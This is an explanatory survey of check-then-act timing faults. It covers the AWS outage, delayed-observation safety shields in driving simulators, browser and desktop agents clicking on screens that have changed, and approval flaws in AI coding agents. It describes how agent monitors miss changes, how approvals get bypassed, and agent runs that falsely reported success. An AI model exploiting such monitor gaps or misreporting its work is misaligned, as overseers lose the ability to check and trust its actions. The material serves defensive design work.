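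AWS's enactors already had a lock that the receiving system checked. Other AWS services keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the enactors might have to work when DynamoDB was down, so the team built theirs from a text record in Route 53. The record held a time limit and the name of the enactor that had the lock. Every batch of changes began by deleting this record and creating it again. If the record no longer had the expected contents, the deletion failed, and Route 53 rejected the whole batch. An enactor that had lost the lock therefore couldn't change anything.

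But the slow enactor had waited its turn and still properly held the lock when it installed plan 110. The lock controlled only which enactor could write, and the outage happened because the plan being written was no longer the newest.

An ordinary fencing token would have failed for the same reason. If the lock had issued a new number each time an enactor acquired it, the slow enactor would have received a higher number than the fast one, because it got the lock later. Route 53 would then have accepted plan 110 because it came with the highest token so far.

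A token helps only if the enactor gets it no later than the check it is meant to protect and keeps it until the write. If the slow enactor had taken token 33 when it first checked plan 110, and the fast enactor had taken token 34, the slow enactor's write at step 4 would have arrived with token 33 and failed. To get a new token, the slow enactor would have had to repeat the check, and it would then have found plan 145 in place. An AI agent can make the same mistake if it waits an hour for approval, renews its expired login and then acts on a decision that is now an hour old.

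The plan number would be an even simpler token. A system that had accepted plan 145 for an address would reject plan 110, whichever enactor sent it and whenever that enactor got the lock. AWS could probably have built this test the same way as the enactors' lock, by having each batch delete and replace a record of the current plan number, which amounts to a version check.

A rule that plan numbers may only rise would also stop an operator from deliberately returning to an older plan, so the planner would have to reissue that plan under a new number. But the rule would make the clean-up's assumption true. Once every address had accepted plan 145, no enactor could bring back plan 110, and the clean-up could safely delete it.

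## Driving simulators: safety filters that see the road late

In the AWS outage, Route 53 could have rejected plan 110 if it had compared plan numbers. On the road, no similar check stops a car from hitting a pedestrian when its driving program has outdated information. The program has to decide from observations that are already old, and it can't wait for better ones because the car keeps moving.

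Engineers who work on robots and self-driving cars sometimes add a shield, a program that overrides a controller's action if the action could lead to an unsafe state. A shield can replace "accelerate" with "brake", whereas Schneider's monitors could only halt a program, which is little help in a moving car.

Ordinary shields treat the latest observation as the current state of the world. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) worked out how to build shields for observations that arrive late.

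### Braking on an old observation

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a fallen tree and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2b = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m.

A shield with current information can leave the controller alone until the tree is 10 m away. If each observation arrives 0.5 seconds late, the car has covered another 5 m by the time the shield reads "10 m". The tree is then only 5 m away, and the car hits it at about 7 m/s. The shield checked a correct distance against a correct rule, but the distance belonged to the road of half a second earlier. It has to brake when the observation shows

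10 × 0.5 + 10 = 15 m.

This assumes that the car kept a steady speed during the half second. The shield can check this by storing the commands sent since the observation. If the car was already braking, an observed distance of 10 m is still enough. If it was accelerating at 2 m/s², the distance must be at least about 17.4 m.

The shield has no such record for other people. Cano Córdoba and colleagues model a pedestrian who can move 1 m in any direction in half a second. After a delay of 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 3 m of the observed position, and the shield's action has to be safe for all of those positions.

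### Safety as a game against the environment

The method treats safety as a two-player game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment makes a move, such as a pedestrian's step, and the agent then chooses an action, such as braking. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.

A computer solves the game in advance by working backwards. It marks the unsafe states, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked one whatever the agent does, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region W. Without a delay, the shield permits these actions in state s:

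ρ₀(s) = {a : action a leads from s to a state in W}.

With a delay of d steps, the shield knows only an old state s and the actions a₁, …, a_d that the agent has taken since. Let F(s, a₁, …, a_d) be the forward set, which contains every state that those actions could have led to, given all the moves open to the environment. A new action a must be safe in all of them:

a ∈ ρ₀(s′) for every s′ in F(s, a₁, …, a_d).

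This condition resembles the knowledge monitor's, which counts something as known only if it holds in every possible state, but it doesn't guarantee that the shield will always have an action to permit. Suppose a cyclist ahead may swerve left or right, and the car can safely pass only on the opposite side. Until the shield detects which way the cyclist went, it can't permit passing on either side. If the car is also too close to stop, no permitted action remains, so the shield should have slowed the car earlier.

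Cano Córdoba (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, sets out the full calculation. It starts with the shield for no delay and adds one step of delay at a time:

ρ_d(s, a₁, …, a_d) = ⋂ ρ_{d−1}(s′, a₂, …, a_d),

where the intersection runs over every state s′ that the shield might observe next, after s and a₁. At each stage the algorithm also removes actions that could later leave the shield with nothing to permit. The algorithm comes from earlier work by Chen, Fränzle and others on games with delay, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues turned it into shields.

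The number of possible action histories grows exponentially with the delay d. For the road junction described below, computing the shield took 1.5 seconds with no delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three steps. This computation happens before the car sets off.

### Choosing the replacement

A pre-shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the controller's choice and replaces it if it isn't permitted, so it needs a way to pick the replacement when several actions are safe.

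Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two measures, robustness and controllability. The robustness of a state is the smallest number of steps from it to an unsafe state. Its controllability is the longest delay under which the agent can still stay safe from there. The current state isn't available to the shield, so the shield averages the chosen measure over the forward set and picks the action with the best average.

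In their experiments, the two measures usually led to the same action, but Cano Córdoba proves in the thesis that they can differ by any amount. A state many steps from danger may be uncontrollable because the environment makes a hidden choice that decides which later action is safe. If the environment has only one possible move, however, even a state one step from danger may be controllable under any delay. For example, a car beside a wall is close to an accident, but the wall does not move, so an hour-old observation of its position is still accurate.

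### Tests in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, after making its standard automatic driver more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic control, and the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car braked or accelerated. In the other scenario, pedestrians were near a crossing, and the shielded car was not allowed to drive faster than 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who was closer to the crossing than the car was.

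The shield worked in steps of 0.5 seconds, and the observations were up to three steps (1.5 seconds) late. The researchers deliberately underestimated the brakes, so the shield's model allowed braking at only 2 m/s². At that rate a car needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the longest delay adds 15 m.

The shielded car had no collisions at the junction from any of the tested starting positions and speeds, and it never broke the rule at the crossing. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and intervened over a longer period. It also switched on and off several times in one run because it assumed the worst case for the other car, which often did something milder.

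At the crossing, the car occasionally entered states where the shield permitted no action. The calculation should rule this out, but the model rounded distances and speeds, so it didn't match the simulator exactly. The good results therefore came partly from the cautious model as well as from the proof.

For CARLA, the researchers plotted the interventions without giving totals. They counted interventions in a simpler test, in which a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it at random and the shield prevented collisions. The thesis adds results for pre-shields, counting an intervention whenever the robot's preferred action was not on the shield's list of allowed actions. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

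| | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions, post-shield using robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, post-shield using controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |
| Treasures, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures, post-shield using robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
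| Treasures, post-shield using controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |

With the robustness shield, three steps of delay raised interventions by about a third and cut the number of treasures the robot collected by more than a third. The pre-shield intervened more often, but the robot collected more treasures, probably because it could choose whichever permitted action best suited its task.

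### Late decisions and late brakes

Even with a fresh observation, a shield can act too late because it makes decisions only at intervals. If the shield in the braking example can act only every half second, the car may travel another 5 m before the next decision, so the threshold rises from 15 m to 20 m.

Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, studied this with a simulated car steering around obstacles. The usual filter takes over at the boundary of the region from which a collision is unavoidable. Borquez widened that region to include every state from which the worst possible steering and disturbance could bring the car into it within one interval. With intervals of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, 5 to 11% of runs were safe with the usual boundary and 67 to 86% with the wider one.

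Many runs still failed, even though the simulated filter knew the car's exact position and Borquez gives a proof that the wider boundary is enough. The wider boundary makes the filter take over in time, but the filter then uses a steering rule designed for a car that can correct its course continuously, which this car could not do. Borquez therefore describes the method as an improvement without a full guarantee.

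Delay can also come after the decision. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, simulated a cruise control whose commands took 1.2 seconds to affect the car. With a filter that ignored this delay, the car broke the limits on both following distance and acceleration. The car stayed within both limits when the filter used the current state and the commands already on their way to predict the state 1.2 seconds later, then checked the new command against that prediction. One predicted state was enough because the car in front held a constant speed, whereas the shield in CARLA had to allow for anything the other car might do.

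When Kiss and colleagues set the filter's assumed delay to 0.6 seconds, the car again came too close. An extra margin for prediction errors fixed this. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) describes a filter that can be less cautious because it estimates the delay while it runs. Its designers still have to supply an upper limit on the delay.

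All these filters also depend on correct observations. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) deals with robots that update their map at each sensor reading, where a newly detected obstacle can turn an area the robot had counted as safe into an unsafe one. The paper's guarantee holds only if the map is valid. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes working out how such guarantees combine with perception errors as a critical open challenge.

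### What carries over to software agents

A shield looks ahead, so it could prevent the case in which the agent properly deletes Monday's backup at 01:57 and the nightly job then deletes Tuesday's. If the game includes the job as a move by the environment, deleting Monday's backup would take the game out of the winning region, so the shield blocks that deletion and protects the last backup without having to stop the job.

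Refusing to act is also easier for a software agent than for a car, because doing nothing is usually safe for software, though perhaps not halfway through moving a customer's data. If the server can test the condition at the commit point, the monitor doesn't need to guess what has changed. The worst-case method is more useful where the server doesn't offer that test, as on a website that accepts whatever the agent submits.

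But the guarantee requires a known maximum delay. Researchers chose the delay in CARLA, whereas on the web a page may load slowly, or a person may not approve an action until the next morning. Measurements of how long browser and desktop agents take to act give typical delays, not maximum ones. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (2023) handles random delays in controlling a small car over a wireless link, but its method requires knowing how those delays are distributed.

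A monitor can limit the age of its observations to d by discarding any that are older. As with a lease, the request may still arrive late, so the server would also have to reject late requests.

The guarantee also requires a model of how the world can change. Physics limits how far a pedestrian can walk in half a second, but a web page's price, recipient or button can change completely between two readings. If the model allows every possible change, the forward set contains every state, and the shield has to forbid any action that would be harmful in even one of them. Allowing for too wide a range of motion causes a similar problem in driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) assumes typical driving in its calculations because allowing for extreme accelerations would flag nearly every object as a collision risk.

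Designers could learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a set of possible models, so that errors in a single estimate don't undermine the shield. Its guarantee holds with a stated confidence, but that confidence would mean little on a website that its owner or an attacker can change in ways unlike anything in the data.

A shield can also allow actions with a small enough risk. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba describes shields that permit an action if its chance of avoiding harm is at least a fraction λ of the best chance available, and shows that the risks can add up. Suppose an action causes harm one time in ten and otherwise returns the agent to the same state, where a perfectly safe action is also available. With λ = 0.9, the shield permits the risky action every time. If the agent takes it 20 times, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.9²⁰,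 or about 88%.

In a closed system, designers can instead restrict what the environment can do. If they remove the nightly job's permission to delete backups, and no other program has that permission, the forward set no longer contains a state in which Tuesday's backup has been deleted. The shield can then let the agent delete Monday's backup based on an older observation, provided that Tuesday's backup is complete and doesn't depend on Monday's.

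## Browser and desktop agents: acting on a screen that has changed

Designers can't restrict the environment this way on the open web. A browser agent works on pages that other people control, and the pages' scripts, timers and advertisements keep running while the agent decides what to do. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) points out that such agents usually get one screenshot per action, so they don't see what happens between screenshots.

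Most of the changes that agents miss are ordinary. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) lists cookie banners that appear on a timer, background updates that rewrite part of a page, session timeouts, and outside scripts that move page elements. Agents on phones have the same problem. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that decides to tap "send" on a message, but a call comes in before the tap, so the agent answers the phone instead.

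### Seconds between the screenshot and the click

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between each screenshot and the resulting click or keystroke on an Ubuntu desktop. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked on ten tasks from OSWorld, a standard test set for desktop agents. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

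Ten tasks is a small sample, but other measurements are similar. Qian and colleagues found average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on phones, depending on the agent and the task. Smaller models don't remove the gap. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) cites a test on live devices in which agents with about 8 billion parameters averaged 2.6 to 10.6 seconds per step.

The model's reasoning takes up most of the gap between seeing the screen and acting on it, so safety measures that add reasoning make the gap longer. Qian and colleagues note that rules forcing an agent to think before acting have this effect. Xu estimates that having a second language model recheck the screen would add about five seconds, nearly as long as the gap itself. Agents can also miss things outside the gap. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that two common test programs wait two seconds after every action. This probably gives the screen time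 to settle, but a message could appear and vanish during the wait.

Tests that pause the screen while the agent thinks hide these problems. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to click a notification that disappeared after 4 seconds. The agent took 5.3 seconds. It chose the right target each time, but it succeeded in every trial when the screen was paused and in none when the screen kept running.

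### The first study: changes between two tool calls

The first study of TOCTOU faults in language-model agents dealt with tools instead of screens. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), which shares its main title with the phone study, looked at agents that read something with one tool call and rely on it in a later one. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book a meeting in it.

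TOCTOU-Bench draws on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test set that simulates banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging service Slack. It excludes tasks that tested a different kind of attack or needed fewer than two tool calls, which leaves 66. The researchers read through the correct sequence of calls for each remaining task and found 56 in which a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was still true. That figure counts opportunities for failure rather than actual failures.

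They tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model:

- Prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring watches for risky pairs of tool calls. GPT-4o had picked out these pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of exposed tasks when it followed the reference sequences and 14% when it followed the agent's own plans.
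- Tool fusing joins a risky pair into one tool that runs both steps in quick succession. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average time between the steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

All three together reduced the share of executed runs with such a fault from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a drop from roughly eight runs to five, which is too few runs to show much.

Tool fusing looks the most useful of the three, but it has two limits. Running two calls in quick succession doesn't make them indivisible, so another program can still act in the remaining 0.07 seconds. The model also can't read the first result before the second call, so a fused tool suits only conditions that a program can test. For example, it could delete the older backup if a newer one exists, but it couldn't read a discussion and invite whoever seems most concerned.

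The state integrity monitor checked only which tools the agent called, not whether anything had changed. Later studies compare the state itself just before the agent acts. They also examine single steps, in which the agent reads a screen and then clicks on it, and run agents on pages that actually change.

### When the same click has a different target

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example from the Forbes home page. The page first shows an article link. An advertisement then loads and covers part of it, and an agent that had decided to click the link clicks the advertisement instead.

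They define the fault with two states of the page. Let s_c be the state when the agent observes the page and s_u the state when its action takes effect. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The fault occurs if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

Only the second part is needed, because the same action can't have two different targets in the same state. A page can therefore change a great deal without causing a fault, as long as the action still has the same target.

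They distinguish three kinds of change. The table gives an example of each from their test set, DynWeb.

| Kind of change | What the agent read | What was true when it acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | The item to buy is at a certain place on the page | An advertisement is there and the item has moved down | The agent clicks the advertisement |
| Data | A plane ticket costs $500, and the user's limit is $600 | The ticket costs $700 | The agent buys a ticket that is too expensive |
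| Expiring state | A one-time password is valid | The password has expired | The site rejects the login, and the agent may keep trying and failing |

The formal condition fits layout changes best. When the ticket price rises, the click still lands on the same "buy" button, so the condition holds only if the price counts as part of what the action refers to. When a password expires, the agent may still type the right characters into the right field, and only the password's validity has changed.

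### Ten agents on fourteen cases

DynWeb has nine purpose-built cases in which the page changes on a fixed schedule. Jiang and colleagues added five real sites: the rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, the live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once. They ran ten open-source agents on all fourteen cases. Seven click at screen coordinates, while the other three name a page element, such as a link, and the browser finds it. The table shows how many combinations of agent and case ended in a fault.

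| | Layout (5 cases) | Data (7 cases) | Expiring state (2 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven agents that click coordinates | 35 of 35 | 49 of 49 | 14 of 14 |
| Three agents that name elements | 0 of 15 | 21 of 21 | 6 of 6 |

The built pages were designed to make a change fall within the gap, so these figures show what happens in that case but not how often it arises in ordinary use. Some of the faults are also mild. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had since changed, a mistake that a person reading the price aloud could easily make.

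The difference in the first column comes from what each action refers to. A click at coordinates lands on whatever is at that spot, while an action that names an element still reaches that element if it has moved. If the element has disappeared, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. How the agent reads the page matters less. Midscene, one of the seven, reads the page's structure as well as its appearance, but it acts through coordinates and failed every layout case.

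Naming the element doesn't help when the page's data has changed, because the agent still presses the button it meant to press. The $600 limit was part of the agent's reasoning, but the action it sent to the browser specified only the "buy" button.

The same applies to a monitor that approves actions one at a time. If it approves a click at certain coordinates, it has approved only a spot on the screen. Approving a press of a named button does specify the button, but it doesn't limit the price the agent may accept by pressing it.

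### A last check before the click

Jiang and colleagues added a monitor to one of the agents that had failed every case, a sample program from OpenAI. It works in three steps:

1. When the agent observes the page, the monitor starts recording changes. It watches for new or missing elements, altered text, changes in the size of visible elements, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does, such as a link's address. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour.
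2. The agent plans its action while the recording continues.
3. Just before the action, the monitor looks at the record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers ran each of the fourteen cases ten times and counted a case as failed if the fault occurred even once. All fourteen failed without the monitor and none failed with it. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step. They also tried telling the model to watch for page updates, but this made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because a warning gives the model no newer information about the page.

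The browser receives the check and the click as separate commands, so a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between them, during which the page could still change. That gap is about 77 times shorter than the roughly 10 seconds of planning. The browser also reports changes with a slight delay, so the monitor can miss a change that has just happened.

To estimate the remaining risk, they assumed that the agent's planning time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds. If the page changes once, the chance that the change falls in a remaining window of w seconds is at most

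w / (b − a).

Planning took roughly 10 to 15 seconds, so the chance would be at most 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In two sets of 1,000 trials with deliberately timed page changes, the fault occurred twice in one set and three times in the other. This is reassuring only if the planning time is hard to predict. Dean and Hu's defence against Unix races relied on a similar assumption about timing and failed against an attacker who could synchronise with the program.

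Only the browser could completely close the gap between checking the page and acting on it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it could either briefly freeze the part of the page around the target, or accept an action with a condition attached and carry it out only if the condition still holds. The second option would be a predicate check for web pages. For example, the agent might submit "press this button if the price next to it is still $500".

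Even then, the price on the page is only the browser's copy of the price on the shop's server. If the server raises the price before the page refreshes, the page still shows the old one, and both the monitor and the browser's condition would let the purchase through. To prevent this, the shop would have to accept a maximum price with the order and check the current price against it when taking payment.

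### Checking a whole desktop

A monitor inside a web page can't detect a window that another program opens on top of the browser. Xu therefore built a check for the whole desktop. It takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one on which the agent based its decision. There are three layers, and any of them can cancel the action:

- The first compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the point that the agent is about to click.
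- The second compares the rest of the screen and cancels the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
- The third compares the lists of open windows and looks for new ones with words such as "warning" or "alert" in their titles.

In 135 trials, a new notice or window appeared after the agent's screenshot. In 45 others, a hidden window came forward and covered the button. The check stopped the action in all 180 trials and took less than 0.1 seconds each time. As on the web, the screen can still change in the short interval between the new screenshot and the click.

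When a notice appeared in a corner of the screen, only the second layer detected it, because the area around the target looked the same. When the hidden window came forward, only the first layer detected the change, since the window had been on the list of windows all along.

In another 45 trials, the page looked exactly the same before and after the change, but the button now sent the order to a different destination. The check let 44 of these actions through and stopped one because of an unrelated animation. The results were similar with agents based on two other models.

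The check was recent and worked as designed, but it could observe only pixels and window titles, and the change affected neither. Repeating an observation more often, or closer to the action, can't reveal something it doesn't cover. Xu concludes that the desktop check needs a fourth layer that reads the page's structure.

Abrich (2026) makes this point more generally in *Screenshots Are Not State*. If the deciding fact is off-screen, such as a record in an unopened tab, a screenshot of the visible window gives neither a person nor a model any further information about it. The monitor has to open the right view, read the saved record back, or consult a log that survives crashes. To protect a payment, a designer should therefore have the monitor read the recipient and amount where they are stored.

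### How often a strict check stops harmless actions

A check that cancels an action after any change will also cancel many actions that were fine. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving content can set off their monitor unnecessarily. Their evaluation measured faults and delay but not needless cancellations, and it counted a cancelled action as a success because no fault occurred. On Yahoo Finance, where the price changes every few seconds during trading hours, such a check would probably cancel nearly every action of an agent that plans for ten seconds, leaving the agent safe but almost useless.

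Good figures for ordinary pages are scarce. *Region4Web* (2026) measured how much a page's structure changed between an agent's steps. No elements appeared or disappeared in 52.9% of steps, so at least one did in the other 47.1%. The second figure is only a rough guide to how often a strict check would be triggered, because it includes changes caused by the agent's own action, such as a menu opening, and leaves out changes to text, such as prices.

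Xu ran 30 trials without interference, and the desktop check cancelled nothing. But with only 30 trials, the true rate of false cancellations could still be as high as about 10%. The test desktop also had little on-screen activity. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the 0.2% threshold is about 4,100 pixels, or a 64-pixel square. A small video playing in a corner would exceed that.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. Abrich gives the formula. If a check wrongly stops a harmless step with probability ε, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false stop in T steps is

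1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

At a rate of 5% over 25 steps, this comes to 72.3%. At 10%, which is consistent with Xu's trials, it would be about 93%.

One response is to make the check less sensitive. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that takes a "fingerprint" of the page before and after each action to see whether the action had any effect. The fingerprint records the page's address, its title, the number of elements, the length of the text, the scroll position and which element is active. Unlike a pixel comparison, it isn't affected by ticking clocks or rotating promotions.

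That suits Han's purpose but would be risky as a safety check, because a rotating promotion is what misdirected agents on eBay and Amazon. The fingerprint also missed a label being replaced by another of the same length, until Han added a step that compares the text itself in some situations. A price rise from $500 to $700 also leaves the length unchanged. A monitor can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones by size, so it needs information about which facts the action depends on.

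Abrich instead recommends checking only the actions that change something outside the browser, such as submitting a form or sending a message. Typical office tasks have 15 to 60 steps but only one to three such actions. With three checks and the same 5% false-stop rate per check, the chance of a false stop during a task falls from 72.3% to about 14%.

This works only if the monitor can recognise those actions in advance. The phone agent meant to send a message but answered a call, and an agent that clicks coordinates could similarly mean to open an article but confirm a purchase instead. A monitor that skips this click because the agent described it as reading would miss the purchase. Either the monitor has to classify the click by what is under the pointer when the click lands, or the agent has to name the element it intends to click, so that the action fails if it would hit something else.

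Even when few actions are checked, the checks can interrupt correct work. Abrich tested a strict version on 52 runs of hospital office tasks. It checked the saved results as well as the action, and stopped whenever it couldn't confirm that the work was right. Runs that wrongly reported success fell from 32 to 1. But the program handed 45 of the 52 runs to a person, and about 17 of those had done the job correctly. The number of tasks the agent finished correctly without help fell from 20 to 6.

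### Correcting the action instead of cancelling it

After a cancellation, the agent can look at the page again and reconsider, but the page may change again before the agent acts. Berenson and colleagues warned that long database transactions could keep aborting for a similar reason.

Chen and Wang compared three responses to a change on the screen while the model is still deciding. The agent could keep its original action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or keep the decision and update only the detail that had changed, such as the position of the click. One task was to click a moving balloon, and another was to type a code that the page might replace. The table shows the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

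| What changed | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Page replaces the code once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

The first row shows that reacting to a change can be worse than ignoring it. At 2 pixels per second, the balloon was still under the original click when the click landed, but restarting the model added so much delay that the new click missed. Restarting worked well only when the page changed once and then stayed still. An update took about a thousandth of a second, whereas restarting added as much as 6.1 seconds.

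Updating doesn't help when the decision itself has become wrong. In another task, the agent had to buy or sell according to a signal on a chart, and the signal reversed while the agent was deciding. A new click position can't make "buy" correct when the signal now means "sell", so the model has to decide again. Chen and Wang also wrote a separate update rule for each task that specified in advance which detail to refresh. An agent on an unfamiliar site would first have to work out which details its decision depends on.

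If a monitor approves a click and the agent's software then moves it by 80 pixels, the agent carries out an action that the monitor never saw. The approval covers the moved click only if the monitor approved the target, such as the "continue" button on a particular form, rather than the coordinates.

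## Approvals: when the approved action is not the one carried out

To approve a click, a monitor has to identify a button and perhaps a price. A coding agent's command has more parts that matter, including the program, its arguments, the folder and machine where it runs, and the contents of any script it starts. The person who approves the command may see only some of these, and any of them may change before the command runs.

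Approving an action and carrying it out used to be more closely connected. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of merging a change into a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The person who approved the merge typically used their own login to carry it out. Now the agent's software may hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without the approval. To prevent this, the software has to compare the approval with what it is about to do, because a log of past approvals can't stop the merge.

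### Seventeen flaws in three products

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for the code editor Cursor, the open-source agent OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Security advisories are notices in which vendors describe a flaw and its fix. In all 17 cases, somebody had approved something or set a policy, and the product then did something the approval or policy didn't cover. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action, and nothing had changed in the meantime. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. The table gives some examples.

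| What someone approved | What ran | Change after approval? | What the fix checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command shown in a dialog | The command with arguments that the dialog left out | No | The dialog shows every argument |
| One exact command, permanently | The same program with other arguments | No | The saved approval includes the arguments |
| A command on one machine | The command on another machine | No | The approval came from the machine that runs the command |
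| A plug-in at one fixed version | The newest code on a branch with the same name | No | The code's fingerprint matches the fixed version |
| A script | The script with new contents | Yes | The contents match a copy from the time of approval |
| An outside tool listed in the settings | A different command under the same entry | Yes | An edited entry needs a new approval |
| An action waiting in a queue | The same action, after the operator had tightened the policy | Yes | The current policy still allows the action |

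A last-moment recheck would not have caught the hidden arguments, because the approval was still in force when the command ran, even though the user had approved something else. To fix that flaw, the dialog has to show, and the saved record has to include, everything the product will do. Even a perfect dialog would not have caught the rewritten script, because it would have shown the old one, so the product has to compare the script's contents with the approved version when it runs the script. The vendors filed four of the five changed-fact cases under the standard category for TOCTOU flaws, and none of the other twelve cases.

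A product may need both an accurate approval prompt and a second check when the action is carried out. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes an earlier design that builds the prompt from the pending action and compares details such as the recipient and amount again when the agent sends the action. Claude Code has a version of each. According to Anthropic's documentation, it offers a "don't ask again" option only if the prompt can show everything that option would allow, and when it opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

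OpenClaw now checks a queued action against the current policy when it delivers the action to the machine that will run it. But the machine runs the action later, so the policy can still change after the check.

The 17 cases can't show how common such flaws are, because 13 of them come from OpenClaw. Deciding which cases to include also took judgment. A language model applying the same rules matched Santos-Grueiro's decisions on 18 of 21 candidates.

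Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that in July 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed that six assistants could write to a sensitive file through a symbolic link. In several cases, the approval dialog showed only a harmless file name. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had not yet released a fix. Anthropic argued that it was not a vulnerability, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

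### Unchanged code without an approval

A version check can miss a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that prepares a program for release with a single approval:

1. The agent reads the approval and prepares the release.
2. The owner withdraws the approval. The program, its destination and the release instructions stay the same.
3. The release service compares the program's version with the one in the request, finds them equal and releases the program.

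The service checked the right program and released it correctly. Only the approval had changed, and the version number doesn't show that because it describes the program. If the program's record and the approval were in the same database, the service could check them together as it made the change, but companies often keep approvals in a separate system.

### A permission that nobody gave

Checking the approval as well as the version may still not be enough. Suppose an agent wants to change a support ticket, and the company's policy is that an approval applies only to the version of the ticket for which somebody gave it:

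1. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8.
4. The manager withdraws approval 4. Nobody has withdrawn approval 3.

| | Still in force? | Matches the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

The agent has no permission to change version 8. But a monitor that looks separately for an approval in force and for a record that matches version 8 will find both and allow the change. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling.

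It resembles the mixture of readings that made a backup look complete when its data and its key had never been on the server together. A snapshot would have prevented that mistake, but it doesn't prevent pooling, because every fact in the table is true at the same moment. The monitor's error is in the logic. It checks that

for every condition, some approval meets it,

when it should check that

some approval meets every condition.

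Pooling can happen without forgery if one program collects the facts separately and loses track of which approval each belongs to. So far, however, it has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro's proposed rule, commit-time authorization, requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect at the commit point. A justification J has five parts:

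- The grant g is an approval or other permission that is still in force and covers the whole effect.
- The premises P are outside facts on which the approval depends, such as the ticket's version or a script's contents. A payment may depend on a budget that another agent has since spent.
- The dependencies O are steps that must finish first, such as another worker's review.
- The binding b ties the justification to the request's target, operation and content, so that an approval for ticket 42 can't authorise a change to ticket 99.
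- The eligibility condition e requires the line of work that produced the request to be still active. If somebody has cancelled it, the request fails.

A policy states which premises, dependencies and eligibility conditions apply to each type of action. It must always require a grant and a binding. If c is the effect and 𝒞 is the set of available justifications, the rule is

authorised(c) ⇔ there is a J in 𝒞 such that live(g, c) ∧ current(P) ∧ ready(O) ∧ bound(b, c) ∧ eligible(e).

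All five parts must belong to the same J. So that the monitor can check this, the owner of each fact signs it together with an identifier for the justification. In the ticket example, the grant from approval 3 and the version from approval 4 have different identifiers, so the monitor rejects the combination.

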